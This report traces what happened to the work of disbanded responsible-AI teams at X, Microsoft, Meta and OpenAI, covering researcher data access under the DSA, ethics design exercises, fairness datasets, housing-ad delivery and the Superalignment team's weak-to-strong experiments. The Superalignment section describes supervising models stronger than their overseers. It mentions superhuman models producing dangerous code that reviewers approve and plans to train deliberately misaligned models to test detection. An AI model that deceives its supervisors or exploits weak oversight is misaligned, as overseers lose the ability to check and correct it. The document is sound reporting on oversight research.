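In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million. The fine, the first under the act, also covered the design of X's blue checkmarks and its advertising records. The Commission found that X had restricted which researchers were eligible for data access, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting data independently, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The Commission also stated in the decision that platforms may not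 use prices to restrict research, and that their contracts may not ban scraping, the automated copying of web pages.

X then submitted a plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. X promised free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions on applications, and terms that expressly let them scrape public data, according to Tech Policy Press' *What X's corrected action under the DSA fixes on data access*. An outside auditor will check the results. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan "overall inadequate". MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, so in early December 2026 the deadline was more than a month away.

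If X keeps these promises, much of the research the API once supported could resume, at least on risks in Europe. Audits of the feed would gain less, because a personalised feed may not count as public data, so the permission to scrape might not cover test accounts.

X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission said it would defend the fine. Researchers might not need the Commission if they could sue platforms themselves, but Peers writes that the case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the act.

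The route for vetted researchers matters most for the work of Twitter's former team, because records of who saw which post are not public. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications across all platforms and were still assessing them (European Commission, 2026). Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't require a company to run an experiment for them, so they could repeat the amplification study only if X still keeps some users on an unranked feed.

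## Microsoft's ethics and society team and its product-design work

Microsoft's ethics and society team mostly advised colleagues who were designing products, and little of that advice became public, so counting later papers can't show whether its work continued. The exercises the team released, a memo that reached the press, and the later history of the product the memo was about are better evidence.

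### Three exercises for product teams

A former employee told Platformer that the team helped product staff apply the rules of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and wrote new ones where the company had none. In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the team's leader describes ethics as a design problem, which is why the team employed psychologists, ethicists and user researchers alongside designers and engineers.

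The team put three of its exercises into a public toolkit: Judgment Call, Harms Modeling and Community Jury. A hypothetical doorbell camera that recognises visitors' faces can illustrate how each works.

*Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019), presented at a design conference, describes the card game Judgment Call. Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game* explains how to play. Players choose a product and list the people it affects directly, affects indirectly or excludes. Each player then draws cards that assign a stakeholder, a rating and one of Microsoft's principles, such as privacy or fairness, and writes a product review from that stakeholder's point of view. A player who draws a delivery driver, a low rating and privacy might complain that cameras all over town now record the driver's route. The reviews give the group something specific to discuss, and a junior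 designer can raise an awkward problem as part of the game.

Harms Modeling is more systematic. According to Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, the group asks what customers and other affected people value, how they should benefit and how the technology could hurt them. It then completes four kinds of sentence, which for the doorbell might read:

- **Intended use:** If a homeowner uses the camera to log visitors, a home nurse could lose privacy.
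- **Unintended use:** If a landlord uses the log to watch tenants' guests, the tenants could face eviction.
- **System error:** If the camera fails to recognise a neighbour, the neighbour could face a police call.
- **Misuse:** A stalker could use the log to learn when someone is alone.

The group rates how severe, widespread, likely and frequent each harm would be. The exercise is based on threat modelling, in which software engineers list the ways an attacker could break into a system. The ratings are subjective, and the team's leader called the exercise "more of an art than science".

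Both exercises depend on what employees can imagine, but a Community Jury brings in the people affected by the product. For the doorbell, Microsoft might invite drivers, tenants and neighbours as well as buyers. The product's engineers and designers explain it and answer questions, whereas participants in an ordinary focus group don't usually get to question the people who make the decisions. A neutral moderator leads the discussion for at least an hour and a half to three hours. Jurors and staff then look for solutions together, such as deleting strangers' faces after a day.

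### From about 30 people to none

The team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Those who remained said they were too few to carry out their plans. Microsoft eliminated the team on 6 March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

On the recording of the October meeting, an employee asked John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products could do to society. Montgomery declined because "the pressures remain the same", meaning the pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Montgomery also said more of the effort would go into individual product teams and the central group would hand over some of its responsibilities.

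When Platformer reported the closure, Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. It gave no figures in that statement. The number could have grown over the six years but fallen in the last one, and these people don't necessarily do design work. One employee said the closure left a gap in the "user experience and holistic design" of AI products.

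### The memo on Bing Image Creator

The team's 2022 memo on Bing Image Creator is a rare public example of its advice. The team warned that the tool could imitate artists closely enough to threaten their livelihoods. It objected to OpenAI's terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they made, and argued that few artists had probably agreed to let their work train the system. It also predicted that artists' complaints would damage Microsoft's brand.

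The team proposed blocking prompts that named living artists. It also suggested a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither measure before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

Both statements could be true if Microsoft chose a weaker measure. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quotes an early FAQ in which Microsoft offered to let living artists "report their name to us" so it could limit images associated with them. The team's proposal would have required Microsoft to find the names, whereas this offer required artists to discover the tool and complain, and promised only to limit the images. The article is undated, so it doesn't establish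 whether the offer existed at the October launch.

Microsoft didn't release the tool widely until March 2023, the month it closed the team. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* gives several reasons for the wait, including a better model from OpenAI and more time to learn which harmful prompts to block, but doesn't mention artists.

### Who later limited imitation of living artists

In October 2023, OpenAI adopted a measure very close to the team's first proposal. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it made ChatGPT refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist and promised to maintain a list of blocked names.

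OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT, which Willison (2023) published, went further in covering any artist who had worked in the past 100 years. But OpenAI also told ChatGPT to replace the artist's name with three adjectives for the style, a related movement and the artist's main medium. Users could therefore still get a similar picture, though probably a less exact imitation.

Bing used the same image model without the same restriction on copying artists' styles. In *Hands on with Bing Image Creator*, Furze (2023) asked Bing for an illustration in the style of Kelly McKernan, an artist who was then suing other makers of image generators, and Bing produced one. Bleeding Cool's *ChatGPT Won't Copy Artist Styles Including Jim Lee & Frank Frazetta* also reported that Bing lacked this restriction. Microsoft's *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!* named two safety features,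 an invisible watermark and a filter for harmful content, neither of which protects an artist's style.

The memo may have influenced OpenAI, which thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for helping it release the model safely. But OpenAI attributed the rule to concerns among artists, who had been complaining in public for months. It could well have adopted the rule without Microsoft's advice.

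OpenAI repeated the rule when it released a new image generator in March 2025, according to *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* (Jackson, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that the company blocked artists' names but allowed studios' styles, so users could make pictures that looked like films by the Japanese studio Ghibli. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for a later generator doesn't mention living artists. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI dropped the rule, because the company built the new safeguards on the same foundations as the old ones.

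Microsoft's current position is harder to establish. An August 2026 copy of its *Frequently asked questions* about the tool no longer includes the offer to artists. The content policy Microsoft had online in March 2026 contains no rule about artists' styles. The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), for Microsoft's own image model, lists copying "trademarked or other protected material" as a risk, but a style might not count as protected.

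Microsoft could still be blocking names without announcing it. Unlike most of the team's work, outsiders can check this by entering the names of living artists and comparing the results with the artists' work. The test would show what the tool does now, but not who at Microsoft made the decision.

### What remains of the toolkit

Microsoft's public *Responsible innovation* toolkit stayed online for at least a year and a half after the team closed. In October 2024, its documentation page still described all three exercises. The team had planned to add new ones regularly, but the only other entry was guidance on making cloud computing more sustainable.

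By May 2026 Microsoft had rewritten the page under the heading "responsible engineering" and dropped Judgment Call and Community Jury. It kept Harms Modeling but now called it an "informal framework". In March 2026, Microsoft's main list of responsible-AI resources, *Tools and practices*, had included none of the three. It did include a guide to assessing an AI system's impact and a toolkit for designing how people interact with AI, either of which might serve some of the same purposes.

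Harms Modeling may have survived because it resembles the threat modelling that engineers already do. A Community Jury takes more effort, since someone has to recruit the jurors and persuade a product team to spend an afternoon on it. Microsoft hasn't explained the change on the new page, so this is only a plausible guess.

Microsoft's web pages are also poor evidence of whether its employees use the exercises. The company could have kept all three online after staff stopped using them, or removed two that some teams still use. Teams could play Judgment Call without Microsoft's page, since it needs little more than a deck of cards and Everyday Ethics, an outside catalogue of design methods, still explains the rules.

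### The Office of Responsible AI's reviews

The Office of Responsible AI survived the layoffs, and Microsoft has since published far more about its reviews. Its annual responsible AI reports began in May 2024, according to *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025). The ethics and society team had closed 14 months earlier, so there is no report from before the closure to compare them with.

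Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* covers the year to June 2026. In that time the company supported more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" of AI and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It also rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules used in these reviews. Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the sensitive-use cases, which fits Montgomery's description of responsibility work moving into other teams.

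These figures are good evidence that Microsoft still checks its products, but weaker evidence that anyone does what the ethics and society team did. Nearly 2,500 reviews a year is about ten every working day, so many must be much quicker than a Community Jury. A review just before release also comes too late to change some design choices, although Microsoft says its experts now get involved earlier in sensitive cases.

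Some of the projects in the report resemble the old exercises more closely. Microsoft ran workshops in which teenagers helped write guidance on AI companions, and more than 3,000 engineers attended sessions on threat modelling for AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. According to the summary page for Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company also consulted everyday users and over 250 clinicians before releasing Copilot Health, a service that answers health questions.

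The teenagers' workshops come closest to a Community Jury, because the people affected helped produce the result. The clinicians assessed whether a product was clear, helpful and safe, which is closer to expert testing. Threat modelling has the same form as Harms Modeling, but it usually deals with attackers, while two of the four sentences in Harms Modeling concern harm from ordinary use or a fault.

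The design work on Bing also continued after the team closed. In a February 2024 document, Microsoft credited this work to the Office of Responsible AI, its engineering teams, an internal advisory group called Aether, and Microsoft Research, which has its own fairness group. The design measures included notices that users were dealing with an AI system, explanations of its limits and links to its sources. These measures protect Bing's users, whereas the memo was meant to protect artists who might never use it. The team's exercises had deliberately included such people.

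### Former members and verdicts

This team is hard to trace by following its authors, the usual method for a closed team, because Platformer quotes the members anonymously and the paper on Judgment Call has only three authors. Most of the members whom Microsoft transferred in 2022 could have continued the work in their new teams without leaving any public evidence.

Mira Lane joined the team in 2017 and became its partner director, then moved to Google as a senior director on its technology and society team, according to GeekWire. In a post about the old team, Lane wrote that it had approached products "with the mindset of technology stewards". The Google job was on a related subject, but the move doesn't show that Lane took the exercises to Google or had a similar say over its products.

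| Line of work | Situation after the closure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment Call | Gone from Microsoft's toolkit page; an outside catalogue still describes it | Undetermined |
| Harms Modeling | Microsoft still publishes a short version | Continued in house, at least as guidance |
| Community Jury | Gone from the toolkit page; Microsoft has run workshops with some similar features | Undetermined |
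| Applying AI principles to products | Microsoft reviews thousands of products and features | Continued in house for reviews; undetermined for design advice |
| Limits on imitating living artists | OpenAI adopted them in ChatGPT; Microsoft offered artists an opt-out | Moved outside; undetermined at Microsoft |
| A marketplace for artists' own work | Employees say Microsoft did not adopt it before launch | Undetermined |

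Microsoft could confirm or overturn several of these verdicts by publishing a few completed assessments, including the harms staff predicted and the design changes that followed. A higher review count wouldn't help much, because a review can approve a product without changing it.

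## Meta's fairness tools and datasets after the Responsible AI team was dispersed

Staff at Meta made datasets and software that others could keep using after a team was gone, whereas Microsoft's ethics and society team left behind mostly advice. The best-documented example is a system that decides who sees housing ads. A legal settlement required Meta to run it.

### Two teams and a promise

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, when its share price and profits were falling. The team had dealt with possible ethical problems in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Fortune (2022). The Responsible AI team lasted until November 2023, when Meta moved most of its members to generative AI. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* mentions a restructuring of the team.

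In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, held in early November 2023, Meta (2023) wrote that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team to support work on privacy, fairness and transparency. Less than three weeks after the summit, the press reported that Meta had split up the team. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development".

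The same response also mentions Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's research laboratory. FAIR made some of Meta's fairness datasets and was not the Responsible AI team that Meta dispersed.

### Four tests for a dataset

A dataset is *available* if researchers can still obtain it, and *maintained* if someone corrects its errors and answers questions. It is *used* if researchers still test systems with it, and *extended* if someone adds labels, recordings or a new version. A dataset containing recordings of people also needs a maintainer to delete the recordings of anyone who withdraws consent.

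New research that extends a dataset is better evidence that the line of work is continuing than any other sign, whereas continued use shows only that the data are still helpful, since thousands of people can download a file after everyone who made it has moved on.

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) introduced Casual Conversations, one of Meta's fairness datasets. It contains 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid participants, each of whom appears in about 15 one-minute recordings. The participants gave their own age and gender, and annotators labelled their apparent skin tone and the lighting. A developer can run a face detector on the videos and check whether it misses some groups more often than others. The labels also help to separate possible causes of these misses, such as dark skin and a dark room.

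| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The dataset was public in 2022 | Passed then; a new download request would settle it for today |
| Maintained | Would require the date of the last correction or deletion | Undetermined |
| Used | A 2022 study tried out new measures of fairness on it | Passed before the dispersal |
| Extended | Transcripts in 2021, then a second version with about 5,600 people | Passed before the dispersal |

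*Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) added the transcripts to about 846 hours of video, so that researchers could also compare how well speech-recognition programs worked for different groups. The study in the table, *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), used Casual Conversations because few public datasets included participants' self-reported ages and genders.

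All of this evidence predates November 2023, so it can't show whether the work survived the dispersal. A lack of newer versions wouldn't show much yet either. Meta released the original dataset, the transcripts and the second version within 31 months. If the test for small samples is applied to those three releases, a gap in releases would have to last nearly four and a half years, until spring 2028, to be significant. Publication lag would lengthen the wait.

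A dataset can also become outdated even if its files don't change. Annotators labeled skin tone in Casual Conversations using the Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to predict how easily skin burns in the sun and distinguishes poorly between darker tones. Relabeling the videos with a better scale would count as an extension.

### FACET and the datasets made elsewhere

Meta's later dataset, *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), used a better scale for skin tone, the ten-point Monk scale. It has labels for about 50,000 people in 32,000 photos. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone, and they could choose several values because lighting changes how skin looks and annotators often disagree. Other labels cover apparent age and gender, hair, tattoos and 52 occupations or activities, such as nurse and guitarist.

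These labels let developers look for errors that affect only people with a certain combination of characteristics. For example, a program might find people with dark skin and people with coily hair fairly reliably, but often miss people with both. Gustafson and colleagues found differences between groups in all four kinds of vision model they tested.

Eight researchers, all at FAIR, wrote the FACET paper. Dispersing the Responsible AI team therefore didn't remove the group that made FACET, although it may have removed colleagues who used it. The paper does, however, draw on the second Casual Conversations dataset, whose recommendations guided its age groups and its choice of labels for people's appearance.

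Developers may use FACET's labels to test a model but not to train one, because a model trained on them would get a misleadingly good score when tested. Without a maintainer to enforce it, this rule depends on developers' honesty.

Researchers outside Meta were building similar datasets long before the dispersal. Gustafson and colleagues compare FACET with eight others, including Gender Shades, which Gebru co-wrote, and FairFace, which has 108,000 faces. Of the nine, only FACET combines labels for age, gender and skin tone with tests of classifying images, finding people in them and tracing those people's outlines. Others could build a successor without Meta's internal data, but recruiting and paying thousands of people, as Meta did for Casual Conversations, is expensive.

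Fairness Flow is much harder to track. Meta built this software for its own engineers to compare a model's errors across groups, so its use could have stopped or grown since 2023 without any public record.

### How Meta balances the audience for housing ads

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software selects which of those people see it. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that this software discriminated in showing housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

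"Variance" here means the gap between the audience eligible for an ad and the audience that sees it. VRS first calculates each group's share of all the ads shown to eligible users in the past 30 days. It then compares these shares with each group's share of the views of the housing ad:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible to see a housing ad. Over the past month the men saw 30 ads each and the women 20 each, so men account for 3,000 of 5,000 views, or 60%. Meta now shows the housing ad 1,000 times, 450 to men and 550 to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15, or 15%. To reduce it to 10%, Meta would have to shift 50 views from women to men.

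Although equal numbers of men and women were eligible, the variance would still be 10% if each sex received 500 views. The system is designed to match how many ads people normally see on Meta's platforms, so it gives more weight to heavy users.

VRS changes who sees an ad by changing the ad's bid. Ads compete for each available space in an automatic auction. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that an ad's total bid is its value to the advertiser plus a quality score. VRS multiplies the value to the advertiser. For example, an ad with a value of 5 and a quality score of 2 has a total of 7 and loses to a rival with a total of 8. A multiplier of 1.4 raises its total to 5 × 1.4 + 2 = 9, and it wins.

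The program that determines whether to adjust a bid uses a numerical summary of the user's activity and a record of which groups have seen too little of the ad so far. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race. To measure the variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the counts to protect individuals' privacy.

In a two-week live test, VRS reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. A version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% and 30%, respectively. The paper lists only Meta as the affiliation of its 12 authors, so it doesn't show whether any of them belonged to Responsible AI. If they all worked in advertising, the dispersal would have had little direct effect on VRS.

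### Compliance after the dispersal

In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on targets, which put the company under court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. Meta proposed the firm and paid for the reviews, with the department's consent.

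The targets, which set the share of housing ads that must have low variance, rose in stages. This table covers ads with more than 1,000 views. The later figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), and the earlier ones come from its first report.

| Variance | Target, first report (2023) | Result | Target, May to August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
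| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in the table, and its results were better in mid-2024 than before it dispersed Responsible AI, so someone at the company was still running the system and probably improving it. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reports up to the end of 2024, three of them from after the dispersal.

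Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the firm recalculated them from totals that Meta had supplied and could examine the earlier steps only with artificial data. With those data, it found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be about a user's race before counting it. Guidehouse considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

### An outside test

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Southern California tested VRS using only the tools open to any advertiser. They needed ads that they could run both with and without the system. Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads, so they used other ads, such as one for a hair product, and labelled one copy of each as housing. They ran 36 such pairs.

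The estimated racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS, but with VRS on it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they substituted the average result of the ads with VRS on, which assumes that the system works. But ads for hair products, golf and universities ended up with similar audiences, which would be hard to explain if VRS did nothing.

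VRS also reduced the number of people ads reached by about 10% on average and raised advertisers' cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. The settlement allows this, because Meta can close a gap by showing an ad less often to the group that was seeing more of it. When Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget instead of using VRS, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

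The targets have other weaknesses:

- They count views, not people. If the eligible shares are equal, an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance.
- They count a small ad and a huge one equally. Up to 19% of ads may miss the 10% target for race. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta exempts its largest housing ads, only that it could.
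- They cover sex and race separately. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that VRS doesn't address disability, national origin or combinations such as race and sex together.

Meta also chose to extend VRS to job and credit ads, as it had planned in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The system seems much weaker for those ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, Black users accounted for 43% to 44% of the views. Their share was 55% to 60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% with no label. The researchers tested only one ad on three audiences, but the difference is large, possibly because Meta has a legal duty to meet targets only for housing ads.

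### After June 2026

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Five months later, Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* still required American advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads as a special category and to use only approved targeting options. Meta had therefore kept at least some of its safeguards, including limits on targeting for housing ads, which the settlement had required. These rules limit whom advertisers can choose, but the policy doesn't mention VRS, which corrects what Meta's own software does afterwards.

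Meta had planned to apply VRS to insurance and other financial ads from January 2025, though no settlement required it to. That makes it more likely that Meta has kept the system in some form. But Meta could keep VRS and still loosen its standards for housing ads, perhaps to the level that Imana and colleagues found for jobs and credit.

Outsiders could check whether Meta has switched off or weakened VRS by repeating the paired test, as long as Meta still lets advertisers label other ads as housing. The original test used 72 ads with a budget of $20 each, so the ads cost at most $1,440 in total. If adding the housing label no longer changed the racial make-up of the audience, Meta would probably have switched VRS off or weakened it.

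| Line of work | Situation after the dispersal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | Two extensions, both from before the dispersal | Undetermined |
| FACET | Made by FAIR, which was not the dispersed team | Undetermined |
| Fairness Flow | Internal software with no public record of use | Undetermined |
| Balanced delivery of housing ads | Targets met in mid-2024; settlement due to expire in June 2026 | Continued in house until at least August 2024; undetermined since June 2026 |

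## OpenAI's Superalignment team and research on supervising stronger models

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, but it published an experiment that anyone with two language models could repeat, so its research was easier to continue elsewhere than Twitter's. The team was limited mainly by computing power. Much of what happened next depended on where its members went.

OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. Most of Leike's earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

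### The problem and the plan

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, reviewers may reward a dangerous program because it looks right.

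OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem of aligning AI systems more capable than people within four years, by July 2027. The plan was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it with large amounts of computing power to work on aligning more capable systems.

To train this automated researcher, the team wanted AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. It also wanted to learn how models apply what they learn from human supervision to tasks that people can't supervise. The team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour, study what happens inside models (interpretability) and train misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them.

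### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody could test the supervision of superhuman systems directly in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a similar situation instead, with a small model in the role of the human supervisor and a large model in the role of the superhuman system. They did the following for each task:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
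2. They trained the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones, and measured the result.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the ceiling the large model had recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 80%, and the ceiling is 90%. The share of the gap recovered is (80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.67. A share of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the small model's mistakes. The measure is unreliable when the small model's score is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 62%, a one-point change in the large model's score would change the share by 0.5.

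A student model can outperform its teacher here because it has already learned a lot in its original training. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether code works. Training on the teacher's labels only has to bring out the relevant ability, and labels that are mostly right may be enough.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

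| Task | Share recovered with simple training | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; above 40% for some pairs closer in size | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training without labels |

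The confidence method gives the student credit for a confident answer even if it disagrees with the teacher's label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It probably helped by discouraging the student from copying the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited examples, a student trained only to match the labels should copy its teacher perfectly and recover nothing. Students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse as training continued. Even so, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

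Burns and colleagues tried a chain of models, in which each model taught a slightly larger one. This helped a lot with chess puzzles, slightly with language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

The poor result on preferences is the most worrying, because predicting preferences is a central step in training ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

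Even the good results may be too optimistic. The large models had learned from text by people who could do these tasks, so the relevant knowledge may have been easier to bring out than superhuman knowledge would be. A superhuman model will also know a lot about how people think, so it could copy human mistakes more easily than the large models copied a small model's. The researchers could calculate a ceiling only because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human judgement.

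The team used OpenAI's own models and private data on users' preferences. But it released code, and the method works with any pair of weak and strong models, so outsiders could continue the research on a smaller scale.

### AI-assisted criticism and debate

AI-assisted criticism is meant to make the supervisor better, whereas weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor weak. For example, one model writes a program, a second model points out a possible mistake, and a person checks that criticism instead of reading the whole program. This saves effort when checking a criticism is easier than finding the mistake. But the person may still approve a bad program if the critic misses its most serious mistake.

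Debate is a related proposal in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides which answer is right. Its supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose.

Both ideas predate the Superalignment team. One of the three aims of Leike's previous team was to train AI systems to assist human evaluation, and Burns and colleagues cite research on such methods from 2018 and 2022. Other researchers could therefore pursue this work without taking anything over from OpenAI.

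### Grants for outside researchers

OpenAI also paid outsiders to work on these questions. In partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, it announced $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on weak-to-strong training, AI-assisted supervision, interpretability and related subjects. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing power and other research expenses.

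The grant announcement encouraged people with no experience in alignment to apply. Grants like these can keep research going after the funding team closes, because the recipients have their own employers and research plans.

OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute said the fund totalled £27 million and had chosen its first 60 recipients. Its other backers include Microsoft and Anthropic, so alignment researchers outside the companies no longer depend on a single OpenAI programme.

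### The pledge of computing power

When OpenAI announced the team, it promised to spend "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the company never kept this promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to 20%.

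OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, according to Kahn's sources. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The pledge was vague, which makes it harder to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due about 4% by the time it closed, ten months after the announcement.

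The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had since doubled its capacity, 20% of the old total would have been 10% of the new one. The announcement promised the computing power for work on the problem, which it expected many teams to do, so OpenAI could have counted other teams' research toward the 20%.

The team had uses for more computing power and asked for it, but its requests were refused. These refusals are stronger evidence of neglect because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the 20%.

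### The departures of May 2024

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. The sources said his absence left the team with no one influential enough to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

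Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes posts in which Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that the dispute had reached "a breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

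The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and reassigning them. OpenAI said it had begun integrating their work with its other research "weeks ago", Axios reported. If so, OpenAI had started to break up the team before its leaders left.

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) finds it implausible that the team's work had become unnecessary, partly because Leike and Sutskever could easily have switched to other prestigious work at OpenAI. Leike continued to study the same problem elsewhere, which supports Salib's view.

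More people left over the summer. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were still there. This is a rough estimate, as Kokotajlo had left in April, though he still had friends at the company. It covers more people than the Superalignment team and doesn't show whether OpenAI hired replacements.

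The weak-to-strong paper had 12 authors, at least five of whom had left OpenAI by late August 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu. Leike and Kirchner have since published on the same subject at Anthropic.

### AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, makes the Claude models, so its researchers have access to large models and private training data. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, combined two parts of the Superalignment plan by using AI agents to look for better methods of weak-to-strong training. Leike and Kirchner were among the five authors.

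The researchers used two public models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap on a test of which chat answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five days, sharing ideas and code. Their best method recovered 0.97, and the whole search cost about $18,000.

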